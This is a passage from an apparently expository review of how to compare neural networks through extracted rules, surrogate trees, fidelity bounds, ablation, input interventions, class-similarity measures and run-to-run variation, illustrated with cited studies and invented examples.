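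Haldar and colleagues also tried fitting one tree directly to the disagreements, as DeltaXplainer does. The joint tree's score, which combines precision and recall, was on average 90% higher than the direct tree's. Some of the direct tree's scores were close to zero, which inflated the average, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a larger comparison of 90 pairs, the joint tree did better in 62. The direct tree did worst where disagreements were rare, because a tree can then be right almost every time by predicting agreement. The direct tree often did best where the models disagreed on about half of the inputs.

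Most of these pairs were different kinds of model trained on the same data. In one further experiment, Haldar and colleagues changed the data instead. They trained a model, chose a random rule, flipped the labels of some or all of the training examples that satisfied it, and trained a second model with the same settings. Then they checked whether any of the difference rules resembled the chosen rule. They found a match more often when they had flipped a larger share of the labels, and more often with joint trees than with separate ones. Their standard for a match was loose, and none of the models in this test was a neural network. But they knew exactly how the training datasets differed, so they could check the rules against the truth, which was not possible in any of the kernel-based comparisons.

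### Differences in words

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) uses descriptions in ordinary language instead of fitted trees. It gives a language model a sample of inputs with both models' answers and asks it to describe how the two models differ. It scores each description by giving it to a second language model, along with new inputs and one model's answers, and having it predict the other model's answers.

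They compared logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks with one hidden layer on three small tabular datasets. The models in each pair had similar accuracy but gave different outputs for 15 to 30% of inputs. For networks that differed on 20 to 25% of a blood-donation dataset, descriptions by Gemini 2.0 Flash led to correct predictions for 86% of inputs where the networks' outputs matched and 66% where they differed. On a harder car dataset, the figures were 70% and 58%.

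The paper's main result, an overall accuracy of up to 80%, is weak evidence by itself, because copying the first model's answers would be right whenever the two models agree, which is 75 to 80% of the time for these pairs. The separate accuracies for cases where the models agree and cases where they disagree are more convincing. With two classes, copying some answers at random and reversing the rest would give two accuracies that add up to 100% on average. On the blood-donation data they added up to 152%, so the descriptions, perhaps with some help from the inputs, carried information about where the networks differed.

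Showing the language model the structure of the compared models helped mainly with decision trees. On the blood-donation data, Gemini's two scores for trees rose from 83% to 94% and from 70% to 75%. Showing it neural network weights helped little or not at all. All four language models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones might make better use of the weights.

Doda and colleagues also compared a model trained on the original blood-donation data with one trained on a copy in which they had reversed the sign of a quarter of the values for one feature, time since the last donation. For logistic regressions, descriptions by GPT-4o led to correct predictions for 82% of the inputs where the models differed, and descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 88%. The descriptions evidently captured an effect of the altered data, but these percentages don't show whether they named the altered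 feature.

### Where prediction-based comparison applies

All of these methods need two models that accept the same inputs and have the same output classes. The effusion and COVID-19 networks of Ngan and colleagues accept the same X-rays, but the first cannot output "COVID-19" and the second cannot output "effusion", so many of their disagreements would result from the different label sets alone.

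Readers also have to be able to understand the features. A rule about the brightness of one pixel explains very little, which is why Haldar and colleagues describe images and language as an open problem. A researcher could label each photograph with features such as "snow" and "grey fur" and fit the tree to those, but the tree could then reveal only differences that the labels can express.

These methods also miss internal differences that don't affect predictions. If networks G and S from the invented example both classified all 300 new photographs correctly, a tree fitted to their disagreements would be empty, even though the pairs of animals that share neurons in G differ from those in S.

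### What fidelity guarantees

Part of the difference between two sets of extracted rules may come from the extraction, and fidelity limits how large that part can be. Let f₁ and f₂ be the fidelities of two rule sets to their networks, measured on the same inputs. Let d_N be the share of those inputs on which the networks differ, and d_R the share on which the rule sets differ.

On any input where both rule sets match their networks, the rule sets differ exactly when the networks do. The two counts can therefore come apart only on inputs where at least one rule set fails to match. The first fails on a share 1 − f₁ and the second on a share 1 − f₂, so

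|d_R − d_N| ≤ (1 − f₁) + (1 − f₂)

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that the disagreement between two models is never greater than the sum of their disagreements with any third model. This bound uses that inequality.

If both fidelities are 95%, the rate at which the rule sets differ can be at most 5 + 5 = 10 percentage points above or below the rate at which the networks differ. For example, if two identical networks classify 1,000 photographs, and one rule set differs from its network on 50 photographs and the other on a different 50, the rule sets differ from each other on 100 photographs, or 10%, although the networks never differ. The rule sets can also be identical when the networks differ on 10% of the photographs. If the rule sets differ on 30%, the networks differ on between 20% and 40%.

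This is the worst case, and two rule sets that make the same mistakes on the same inputs would give no false difference. But the published results of Haldar and colleagues show that false differences do occur. Each row below compares a neural network with another kind of model, using separate surrogate trees.

| Dataset and other model | Fidelity of the two trees | Limit from the bound | Models really differ on | Precision | Recall |
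|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, boosted trees | 99.996% and 96.9% | 3.1 points | 20% | 96% | 88% |
| Bank marketing, boosted trees | 88.8% and 92.2% | 19.1 points | 26% | 66% | 75% |
| Adult, decision tree | 92.0% and 98.3% | 9.7 points | 8% | 45% | 29% |
| Waveform, random forest | 78.0% and 83.9% | 38.1 points | 11% | 17% | 32% |

In the first row, the real difference between the models is much larger than the possible extraction error, and the rules capture most of it. In the third row, both fidelities are above 90%, but the models differ on only 8% of the inputs, and more than half of the differences shown by the rules are false. Whether a fidelity is high enough therefore depends on how much the models differ.

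The nearly perfect fidelity in the first row is unimpressive because that network was probably very easy to imitate. It was 74.5% accurate on a dataset where 74.7% of the examples belong to one class, which suggests it gave almost all of them the same answer.

The bound also requires both measurements to use the same inputs. It therefore does not apply to the X-ray networks, despite the high fidelity of their rules, because the two tasks used different images. Anyone who has both networks can measure d_N directly by running them on the same inputs. A study that uses rules to describe the differences should therefore report d_N along with the precision and recall of those rules, since two fidelity figures do not show whether the rules identify the inputs on which the networks differ.

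### The right answers from the wrong features

Even perfect fidelity would not show that the rules use the same features as the network. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an example in which two measurements, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. A model outputs "yes" when x₂ is at least zero, and a rule outputs "yes" when x₁ is at least zero. The rule has 100% fidelity, but the model never uses x₁.

Real features are rarely identical, but several together can often stand in for another. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed this with records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted the model to leave out race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

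The researchers then built a model that instead used race and gender and ignored the other two features. They extracted three sets of rules from it, controlling which features each set could contain. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see one of these sets or the model itself.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Students who would trust the model |
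|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First rule set | 97.3% | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Second rule set | 98.9% | Included | Included | 10% |
| Third rule set | 98.2% | Left out | Included | 88% |

The third rule set matched the model on more than 98% of the test cases without showing the features that the students objected to. The students had read a warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes, but most who saw this set still trusted the model. With about ten students in each group, the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 10% and 88% is probably too large to be due to chance.

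Lakkaraju and Bastani made this substitution deliberately, to mislead, but an ordinary extraction method can make it by accident. If every grey animal in the probe photographs stands in snow, and no other animal does, a tree can split on grey fur or on snow with the same fidelity. The method could then extract the same rules from two networks that rely on different features, or different rules from two networks that rely on the same feature. The second error is especially likely if the researcher probes each network with its own training images and the features are correlated differently in the two sets. Adding photographs of grey animals on grass and other animals in snow would separate the two features, and a tree that split on the wrong one would lose fidelity.

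### The price of short rules

A longer rule set can usually imitate a model more closely, but people find it harder to read. On one dataset, Haldar and colleagues allowed their joint trees one more level of questions. The share of real differences that the rules caught rose from 27% to 39%, but the number of rules rose from 33 to 72.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured this trade-off inside networks. Their decompositional method uses the neurons in one layer to describe when a neuron in the next layer is active. The rules have the form M-of-N, meaning that at least M of N conditions must hold. For example, the rule 2-of-{x₁, x₂, ¬x₃} is true when at least two of x₁, x₂ and ¬x₃ are true.

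They define the size of such a rule as the number of literals it would contain if written out with only "and" and "or", which is M × C(N, M). They then choose the rule that minimises

error + β × complexity

The error is the share of inputs on which the rule and the neuron disagree, or 1 minus the fidelity. The complexity is the logarithm of the rule's size, scaled so that the largest possible rule scores 1. A larger β favours shorter rules.

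For one neuron in the first layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothing, they found these rules:

| Rule | Literals when written out | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 6,435 | 2.5% |
| 3-of-4 | 12 | 4.3% |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 13% |

(The paper prints the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but a comparison with its other results suggests that these are fractions with a misplaced percent sign.)

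This neuron was a fairly easy case. Odense and d'Avila Garcez then examined whole layers of three networks for handwritten digits. In two of them, the hidden layers rarely had rules that were both short and accurate, and the third layer, with 128 neurons, was the hardest. The final layer was much easier. A small penalty on complexity reduced the complexity of its rules from 0.7 to 0.06, while fidelity fell only from 99.6% to 98.7%. The third network had learned its hidden layers by reconstructing its inputs, and even its final layer had no accurate rules of any size.

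Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that many inputs to a hidden neuron have too little effect individually to be included in a rule, but have a large effect together. They conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic. But their search considered inputs only in order of weight size, so it could have missed better rules.

Later work also found the last layers easiest to describe with rules, but it has made short rules more practical. The short rules that Geng and colleagues extracted from a language model were far more accurate in the last layer than in the first. These rules predict the network's answer rather than explain each hidden neuron, so they do not directly contradict the 2020 result.

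Training can also shorten the rules, as Padalkar and colleagues' sparse training did. Two networks trained on the same images in different ways can therefore differ in how easily short rules fit them.

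## Tests that disable neurons or measure class similarity without rules

Rules can match a network's answers almost perfectly while using features that the network does not use. Ablation tests more directly whether the network relies on the neurons in a rule. A researcher disables those neurons and checks whether the network's answers change. Other methods measure which classes a network treats as similar without extracting rules, so they can independently check shared-class rules.

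### Necessary and sufficient neurons

In the invented network S, neurons s3 and s8 are usually on together for huskies and wolves. If a researcher sets both to zero and S then fails on huskies, the pair is necessary for recognising them. If the researcher instead sets all the other neurons in the layer to zero and S still recognises huskies, the pair is sufficient.

The pair could easily be necessary without being sufficient, because two neurons that respond alike to huskies and wolves can't be used to tell the two classes apart. A group can also be sufficient without being necessary, if other neurons carry the same information. Both tests disable part of a layer and keep the rest, so if one group is necessary, the rest of the layer is not sufficient.

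Researchers need to measure the damage from disabling a neuron class by class, because a large loss in one class can barely change the average. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, disabled one kernel at a time in a network that recognised 365 kinds of place. Disabling a kernel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Disabling a kernel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. These losses are too large to be due to chance, though with so many classes the worst-hit one will sometimes lose a few points that way.

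### Cutting the connections that rules identify

Fischer and colleagues ran an ablation test on VGG-S, an ImageNet network. For each class, they set to zero the weights connecting the class's output neuron to all the neurons in the last hidden layer that their rules linked to that class. For comparison, they removed an equal number of randomly chosen weights leading to the same output neuron. Removing the weights chosen by the rules reduced accuracy much more for every class, in most cases to zero.

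The rules identify connections that the network needs, but random cuts are a weak baseline. A neuron that is off adds nothing to a class's score, so cutting its connection has no effect. The rules select neurons that are usually on for the class, while a random draw can include many that are usually off.

The control also cut the same number of connections without matching their strength. Zhou and colleagues found that disabling kernels with larger total weights tended to do more damage, so cutting the same number of connections can have very different effects. A stricter control would cut equally strong connections from neurons that are on about as often for the class. It would probably do nearly as much damage, because the class's score falls by the sum of the contributions removed. The test therefore supports the claim that the rules find active, strongly connected neurons, but it does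 not show that the way the rules group those neurons matters.

The published chart compares each class with the 90% quantile of the random results, the accuracy that nine in ten random cuts did not exceed. Comparing with the lowest random results would have been a stricter test.

After the cuts, VGG-S often chose a closely related class. It labelled palaces as monasteries, barbells as dumbbells and fire salamanders as spotted salamanders. Fischer and colleagues suggest that such errors give insight into which classes are similar. The intact network's scores already give the same insight, because cutting the connections to "palace" lowers only the palace score and leaves the other 999 unchanged. If the network now answers "monastery", then monastery already had the highest score after palace before the cut.

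The test also examined one class at a time. For each class, the researchers cut the connections to it from the neurons in all its rules at once, including rules that named several classes, but kept those neurons' connections to other classes. Testing a shared-class rule in network G would instead mean silencing g4 and g11 entirely. If G relies on them to recognize both sled dogs, accuracy should fall for huskies and malamutes and stay about the same for wolves.

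### Muted kernels in the chest X-ray networks

Ngan and colleagues disabled groups of kernels in their effusion and COVID-19 networks by replacing the kernels' outputs with zeros. They began with random kernels, disabling 10% more at each step and repeating the procedure 20 times. For both diseases, average accuracy held up until they had disabled 60 to 70% of the kernels.

This could mean that most kernels do nothing useful, or that many carry the same information. The result suggests at least some duplication. If an effusion network depended on a single kernel, muting 60% of the kernels at random would mute that one in 60% of the runs. The network would be guessing in those runs, so average accuracy would fall from 95% to about 68%. If any one of five kernels were enough, random muting would mute all five in only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the runs, and average accuracy would stay near 92%.

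The researchers then muted the kernels by chest region, using the groups they had formed from the kernels' heat maps.

| Test | Effusion networks | COVID-19 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging to mute | Every combination with both the mediastinum and the cardiophrenic region | The same two regions, with or without the central and peripheral lung |
| Enough to keep accuracy high alone | Mediastinum with central and peripheral lung | Cardiophrenic region with central and peripheral lung and diaphragm |
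| Muting the "redundant" group | A noticeable loss | Almost no loss |

In the effusion networks, muting the kernels for the mediastinum and the cardiophrenic region together reduced accuracy to chance, but muting either group alone did not. Apparently, either group can compensate for the loss of the other. The number of muted kernels cannot explain the drop, because all the regional groups together hold only about a third of the kernels, and muting a random third did little harm.

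The networks therefore needed much the same combination for both diseases, but the combinations that were enough on their own differed. In the COVID-19 networks, muting the cardiophrenic region alone also did more harm than muting the mediastinum alone. Ngan and colleagues again suggest fluid low in the lungs as the reason, but these networks also had more cardiophrenic kernels, so muting that group removed more of the network. Muting equal numbers of kernels from each region would separate the two explanations.

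These tests show which regions networks rely on, but not whether the networks use signs of disease in those regions. A network that recognised an X-ray's source from the outline of the heart would also fail when it lost the kernels for that area.

### How ablation can mislead

Muting the redundant group hardly affected the COVID-19 networks, even though the group contains their contrast kernel, MC. Other kernels may have carried the same information, so this result does not show that the networks ignored contrast.

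*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) gives a simple example from a small network for classifying digits. Removing neuron 12 or neuron 19 alone did little harm to the digit 6, but removing both made the network misclassify a large share of the 6s. Testing one neuron at a time would have suggested that neither mattered. A researcher can measure this kind of backup by comparing the losses:

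backup = loss without both − loss without the first − loss without the second

If the three losses are 60, 1 and 2 percentage points, the result is 57 points, and removing one neuron at a time reveals almost none of the reliance. In the same network, removing either of two neurons improved recognition of another digit, and removing both improved it by more than the sum of the separate gains. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) gives redundancy as a reason why findings about single neurons are hard to extend to whole networks.

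Testing every combination of neurons is impractical because a layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Rules help by suggesting which groups to disable together. The choice of group matters a lot. When Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the kernel whose loss most harmed a chosen class, accuracy for that class fell by about 28 points after five kernels and more than 40 after ten. Removing random kernels had almost no effect.

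Ablation can also exaggerate how much a network relies on certain neurons by putting it into a state that no real image produces. Zero is a normal value for a single ReLU neuron, but a photograph of a husky might never leave s3 and s8 off while the other husky neuron, s12, is on. The later layers were never trained on that combination, so their response to it may be poor evidence of how they normally work.

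Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even values taken from real inputs can combine into an unnatural state. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted as points, always fall within a circle of radius r around their average. Relative to the centre, one input lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second input gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. They also found that three common methods of changing activations produced unnatural states in practice.

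Altered activations that differ from natural ones are harmless if the difference does not affect the part of the computation that a claim is about. They are a problem if they activate pathways that real inputs leave inactive, because the network may then give the answer that a hypothesis predicts, but for a reason that never applies to real images. Grant and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a training penalty that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones.

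The VGG-S test largely avoids this problem because the connections it cut led directly to the output neurons, with no later layers that the change could disrupt. The risk is greater for the muted X-ray kernels, which fed into further layers. A simple check is to repeat the ablation, replacing each kernel's output with its average value, or its value from another real image, instead of zero. If all versions do similar damage, an artefact is less likely.

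### Changing the images instead

Researchers can also leave the network intact and remove a feature from its inputs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppressed shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, texture by smoothing out fine detail while preserving strong edges, and colour by converting the image to greyscale.

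They first showed images from 16 everyday categories to 20 people and to several networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and two versions of one network kept. The shape results are for the finer of two grids, which has 36 pieces.

| | Shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 28% | 80% | 92% |
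| ResNet50, modern training | 62% | 87% | 95% |

The two ResNet50 networks have the same architecture and were both trained on ImageNet, but the modern training method altered the images in more varied ways and made more passes through them. This method more than doubled the accuracy the network kept without shape. Two networks trained on the same photographs can therefore rely on different features, which seriously complicates any claim about datasets.

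To compare fields, Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they adjusted for guessing:

relative accuracy = (accuracy with the feature suppressed − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

For example, if a two-class network's accuracy falls from 95% to 68%, its relative accuracy is (68 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 0.4.

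The networks for everyday photographs lost the most accuracy when shape was removed. Most of the medical networks depended heavily on colour, except the one for chest X-rays, which are grey. The remote-sensing networks depended more on texture than the other two groups did, which makes sense for classes such as farmland and residential areas.

These differences probably come largely from the data, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. In the main results, most of the everyday-image networks started from ImageNet weights, while the medical and remote-sensing networks started from random ones. Starting the remote-sensing networks from ImageNet weights too reduced the loss from suppressing texture or colour by up to 20% in some cases, but the broad pattern remained.

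Each network also saw images from its own domain, and the same filter may remove more useful information from an aerial view of farmland than from a photograph of a dog. The suppression methods also differ in strength. On ImageNet photographs, smoothing left about half of the measured texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the measured shape. This makes it risky to conclude that a network relies more on shape than on texture. Comparing how two networks respond to the same altered images is safer.

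Altered images can be unnatural too. Shuffling creates straight edges between the pieces, so Burgert and colleagues drew those edges on unshuffled images as a control. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet50 kept 54% of its accuracy with only the edges added and 7% with shuffling. The edges accounted for roughly half of the loss, although they also slightly interrupted the outlines of objects.

This kind of intervention can connect the kernels in a rule to something visible. In network S, a researcher could replace the snow in the husky photographs with grass, then check both the neurons and the answer:

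- If s3 and s8 switch off and S stops answering "husky", S probably relies on snow, and these neurons may carry the information.
- If they switch off but the answer stays the same, they respond to snow, but S does not need them to recognise these huskies.
- If they stay on but the answer changes, S uses the background through other neurons.

Raising the contrast of grey X-rays would be a similar test for the COVID-19 networks. It should switch MC on, and if the networks rely on contrast, some diagnoses should change from COVID-19 to healthy. Such tests do not require matching kernels between networks, because the altered images can go through any network.

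### Class similarity from weights, confusions and activations

At least three measurements of class similarity need no rules, and each uses different information.

The final layer's weights are the easiest to obtain because reading them requires no images. Each class has one list of weights, and if two lists are nearly the same, the classes get similar scores for every input. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, scale these lists to the same magnitude, then repeatedly join the most similar classes and groups until they form a tree. They prefer this tree to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, because WordNet places birds closer to cats than to planes, although birds and planes both often appear against the sky.

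Wan and colleagues' trees for two networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs differ considerably. The tree for WideResNet, which is 97.6% accurate, separates all the animals from all the vehicles. The tree for ResNet10, which is 93.6% accurate, groups frogs, cats and aeroplanes together. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the difference in accuracy. Since both networks were trained on the same dataset, a difference between two such trees is not by itself evidence of a difference in data.

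Confusions are another source. Kang and Lin (2021), in *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, define the similarity of classes i and j as the average of the two error rates between them:

Sᵢⱼ = ½ (share of i labelled as j + share of j labelled as i)

If a network labels 12 of 100 huskies as malamutes and 8 of 100 malamutes as huskies, the similarity between the two classes is 0.10. The method builds a tree by joining the classes that the network confuses most, averaging the similarities within each new group, and repeating. It produced almost the same tree for ResNet10 and WideResNet. The main difference was that ResNet10's tree paired frogs with birds.

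Weights and confusions can therefore give different class similarities for the same network. ResNet10's weights group frogs with cats and aeroplanes, while its errors pair frogs with birds. One possible reason is that comparing weights counts every neuron equally, including those that are rarely on. Training also pushes apart the weights of easily confused classes so that the network can distinguish them.

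Confusions describe what the network actually does, but good networks make few mistakes. WideResNet's accuracy implies about 240 errors on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. That is an average of about five for each of the 45 pairs of classes, so the order of the less confused pairs could easily be due to chance.

Distances between activation patterns do not depend on errors. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, studied two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, using 100 photographs each of cats, dogs and cars. For each class, they averaged the activations in the layer before the classifier and divided by the total, so that the values added up to 1. They compared two such patterns, P and Q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over both directions:

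D(P‖Q) = Σₖ Pₖ ln(Pₖ / Qₖ)

The result is 0 when the patterns are identical. In an invented example with three neurons, the husky pattern is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the malamute pattern is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the wolf pattern is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The averaged divergence is about 0.02 between husky and malamute and 1.05 between husky and wolf.

In both networks, cats and dogs had the most similar patterns and cats and cars the least similar, as expected. This is a weak test, however. With only three pairs of classes, a random ordering would put cats and dogs closest a third of the time. The cat and dog photographs also appear to come from one collection and the car photographs from another. Ponde and colleagues call their findings "indicative rather than conclusive".

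In another experiment, a pattern made from Indian road photographs was consistently closer to other Indian road photographs than to Turkish ones, but sleeping and standing cats showed almost no difference. The distance between two classes can therefore depend on which photographs represent them, as mined rules do.

Activation distances can also conflict with shared-class rules. ExplaiNN linked jackfruit and squirrel monkeys through only two neurons, but a distance computed over a whole layer could still place the two classes far apart. Both results would be correct, because a rule can identify a shared feature that is too small to have much effect on the distance.

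### Do shared-class rules predict confusions?

If classes in the same rule share features that the network uses, the network might confuse them with each other more often than it confuses other classes. There can be exceptions. Network G has shared neurons for huskies and malamutes, but it also has g7 for huskies and g2 for malamutes, which may be enough to distinguish the breeds. A general tendency would still support the rules, and checking for it requires only the rules and a set of labelled images.

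The images used to count confusions should differ from those used to mine the rules. If the network mistakes a husky for a wolf, ExplaiNN counts the image as a wolf. Enough such mistakes could create a rule for both classes, which would then appear to predict the same errors that produced it.

Suppose a network has 20 classes, which make 190 pairs, and 15 of those pairs share a rule. On new images, the average confusion rate, as defined by Kang and Lin, is 0.9% for the 15 pairs and 0.1% for the other 175. To see whether chance could explain the gap, a researcher can shuffle the class names in the rules thousands of times and count how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the original. Shuffling the pairs independently would be wrong, because each class belongs to 19 pairs and an easily confused class affects them all. A very accurate network makes few errors, so the researcher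 can instead use the class with the second-highest score, which is available for every image.

A positive result could still come from similarity between the classes rather than from how the network decides. Almost any network will confuse huskies with malamutes more often than with teapots. Comparing G and S on the same images is a better test, because G's rules join the husky to the malamute while S's rules join it to the wolf. If the rules describe how each network decides, G should confuse huskies mostly with malamutes, and S mostly with wolves. If G's rules predict S's confusions as well as they predict G's, they show only which animals look alike.

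Ablation can directly test whether neurons have the roles that the rules suggest. Silencing g7 and g2 should make G confuse huskies and malamutes more often, because only the shared neurons would remain. If this increases confusion much more than silencing equally active neurons from other rules does, G relies on g7 and g2 to separate the two breeds.

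## Repeated training runs and the statistics of a dataset effect

Silencing neurons can show that network G relies on them, but not that G's training photographs produced them. Before attributing a difference in rules to a difference in data, a researcher has to know how much the rules differ between networks trained on the same data.

### Why the same data can yield different rules

Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the examples in random order, one small batch at a time. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) lists the sampling of the training data and parallel calculation on graphics processors as further sources of randomness. Two equally accurate networks can therefore give different answers for particular inputs, which researchers call churn. *Anti-Distillation* (2020) states that when the same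 model is trained twice on the same examples, its two predictions for an input can differ by about as much as the size of the predictions themselves.

Rule extraction also adds variation. A rule that barely shortens ExplaiNN's description of the activations may disappear if a few probe photographs change, and the greedy search may then choose different rules from then on. A surrogate tree's first split can change when two features separate the classes almost equally well.

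*xDNN(ASP)* (2026) gives an extreme case from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and trains five times, each time holding out a different part for testing. Rules extracted by ECLAIRE were 99.5% accurate in one fold and about 65% accurate in another, although the network design was the same. The networks were more than 95% accurate, so much of the gap probably came from the extraction.

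A researcher can measure this part separately by repeating the extraction on one network with many random samples of probe photographs. If the husky and the wolf share a rule in 95 of 100 samples, the extraction is stable for that pair. If they share a rule in only 50 of the 100, a single extraction is as likely to give them separate rules as a shared one.

### The consistency criterion

The idea of checking rules across training runs is old. In their *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), Andrews, Diederich and Tickle set out four measures of rule quality: accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if the rule sets from different training sessions classify new examples alike. (*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* uses the word in another sense, for a set of rules that some network could obey all at once.)

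Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, express the criterion as a probability. If f₁ to f_S are the rule sets from S training sessions, then over the test examples

consistency = Prob(f₁ = f₂ = … = f_S)

This is the share of test examples to which all S rule sets assign the same class. It tends to fall as S grows. Suppose each rule set departs from the common answer on a different 4% of the photographs. Two rule sets then agree on 92% of the photographs, five on 80% and ten on 60%, although no rule set has become less reliable. Average agreement between pairs of rule sets avoids this problem.

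Researchers do not always report consistency, even when they have the runs to calculate it. In *Comparing Methods to Extract the Knowledge from Neural Networks*, Fuller and Wilson (2005) used the 1995 measures to compare two extraction methods but left out consistency, although they had tested each method in five folds. On one of their two datasets, one method's fidelity averaged 91% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, while the other's was almost exactly 100% in every fold.

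The criterion has a more serious limit for comparing datasets, because it concerns only the rule sets' classifications. Ten rule sets could classify every photograph the same way even if five of them group the husky with the malamute and the other five group it with the wolf.

### How much networks vary between runs

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the starting weights by training ten networks of each of two designs on the same CIFAR-10 photographs in the same order. Accuracy hardly varied, ranging from 84.4 to 85.9% for the first design and from 77.6 to 79.0% for the second.

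They then ran the same 1,000 test photographs through every network. For each layer, they calculated how differently it responded to the two photographs in every possible pair, which gave a list of 499,500 distances. These lists can be compared between networks without matching any neurons. The square of the correlation between two lists is their shared variance, which is 1 if two networks separate the photographs in the same way and 0 if their distances are unrelated.

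The first layers were very similar, but the deeper layers, which rules usually come from, shared as little as 44% of their variance in the first design and 71% in the second. In ten copies of AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, the lowest shared variance was 62%.

One result is more encouraging for shared-class rules. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to each class and compared only the distances between the ten averages, shared variance in the first design's last layer rose from 44% to 88%. The networks agreed significantly less on averages of randomly chosen photographs, so averaging alone does not explain the increase. They largely agreed on which classes were close together and disagreed mainly about individual photographs within a class. But these averages use a whole layer, and a rule about two neurons could be much less reproducible.

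Mehrer and colleagues also compared the effects of new starting weights and new images. They split CIFAR-10 into two halves with the same ten classes but no images in common, trained five networks on each half, and compared networks from different halves that had the same starting weights. These networks differed about as much as networks trained on the same images from different starting weights. Two networks trained on different datasets could therefore differ substantially even if both datasets contained the same kinds of photograph. A single pair, as in the flower comparison, gives no measure of this variation.

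Variation depends on how the networks learn. In the study by Mehrer and colleagues, networks were most alike after the first pass through the data and diverged as their accuracy improved. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised shared variance from 44% to about 65% at the best setting.

Other networks vary less from run to run. *Visual perception of liquids* describes 100 networks trained on the same data with different starting weights and training orders. Their activity was very similar, and almost identical in the first layer. This does not contradict Mehrer and colleagues, because the study used a different task and a different measure of similarity. But a figure for normal variation in one kind of network cannot be assumed to apply to another.

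Matching individual features also gives mixed results. The redescription experiment by Mihelčić and colleagues matched most neurons across four ResNets with different random starts, but many of the matches were loose.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, measured variation in the answers. They picked three training images at random, blended them in 2,500 proportions, and counted how often two networks assigned a blend to the same class. They repeated this for 500 sets of three images. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with a standard training method. ViT and MLPMixer are designs without convolutional layers.

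| Network | Accuracy on test images | Agreement between runs on blends |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| VGG | 93.1% | 80.9% |
| ViT | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| MLPMixer | 82.0% | 66.5% |

Two networks can disagree on an image only if at least one is wrong, so two ResNet-18 networks with 95.3% accuracy can differ on at most 9.4% of the test images. They differed on 16.3% of the blended images. Agreement on ordinary photographs can therefore overstate how similarly two networks divide up the space between those photographs.

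MLPMixer was more accurate than ViT but less reproducible, so accuracy does not show how closely repeated runs will agree. Changing the training method raised ResNet-18's agreement between runs from 79.8% to 87.2%, and wider convolutional networks tended to agree more. Agreement was poor in networks just large enough to fit their training data, especially when 20% of the training labels were wrong. If one dataset has more labelling errors than another, the networks trained on it may also vary more, so a comparison should report the variation for each dataset separately.

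### How much surrogate trees vary

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, studied surrogate trees with a linear formula in each leaf. They generated artificial data, trained a model, fitted a tree to its predictions, and repeated the whole process 100 times.

In one setting, with boosted trees as the model, the number of leaves ranged from 2 to 14 for each of two tree-fitting methods, SLIM and GUIDE. Fidelity, which Herbinger and colleagues measured with R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the tree reproduces, hardly changed. SLIM's R² on the training data averaged 0.985, with a standard deviation of 0.006. A reader who saw only a 2-leaf tree from one dataset and a 14-leaf tree from another could easily mistake this variation for a difference between the datasets.

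SLIM and GUIDE were stable in some cases. When the artificial data consisted of four regions with a simple formula in each, both produced exactly four leaves every time under one setting, while the number of leaves varied widely for two other methods. Stability therefore depends on how well a method suits the data, so the same method can be stable for one dataset and unstable for the other.

To check whether trees with equally many leaves divided the inputs in the same way, Herbinger and colleagues used the Rand index:

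RI = (pairs of inputs together in both trees + pairs apart in both trees) / (all pairs of inputs)

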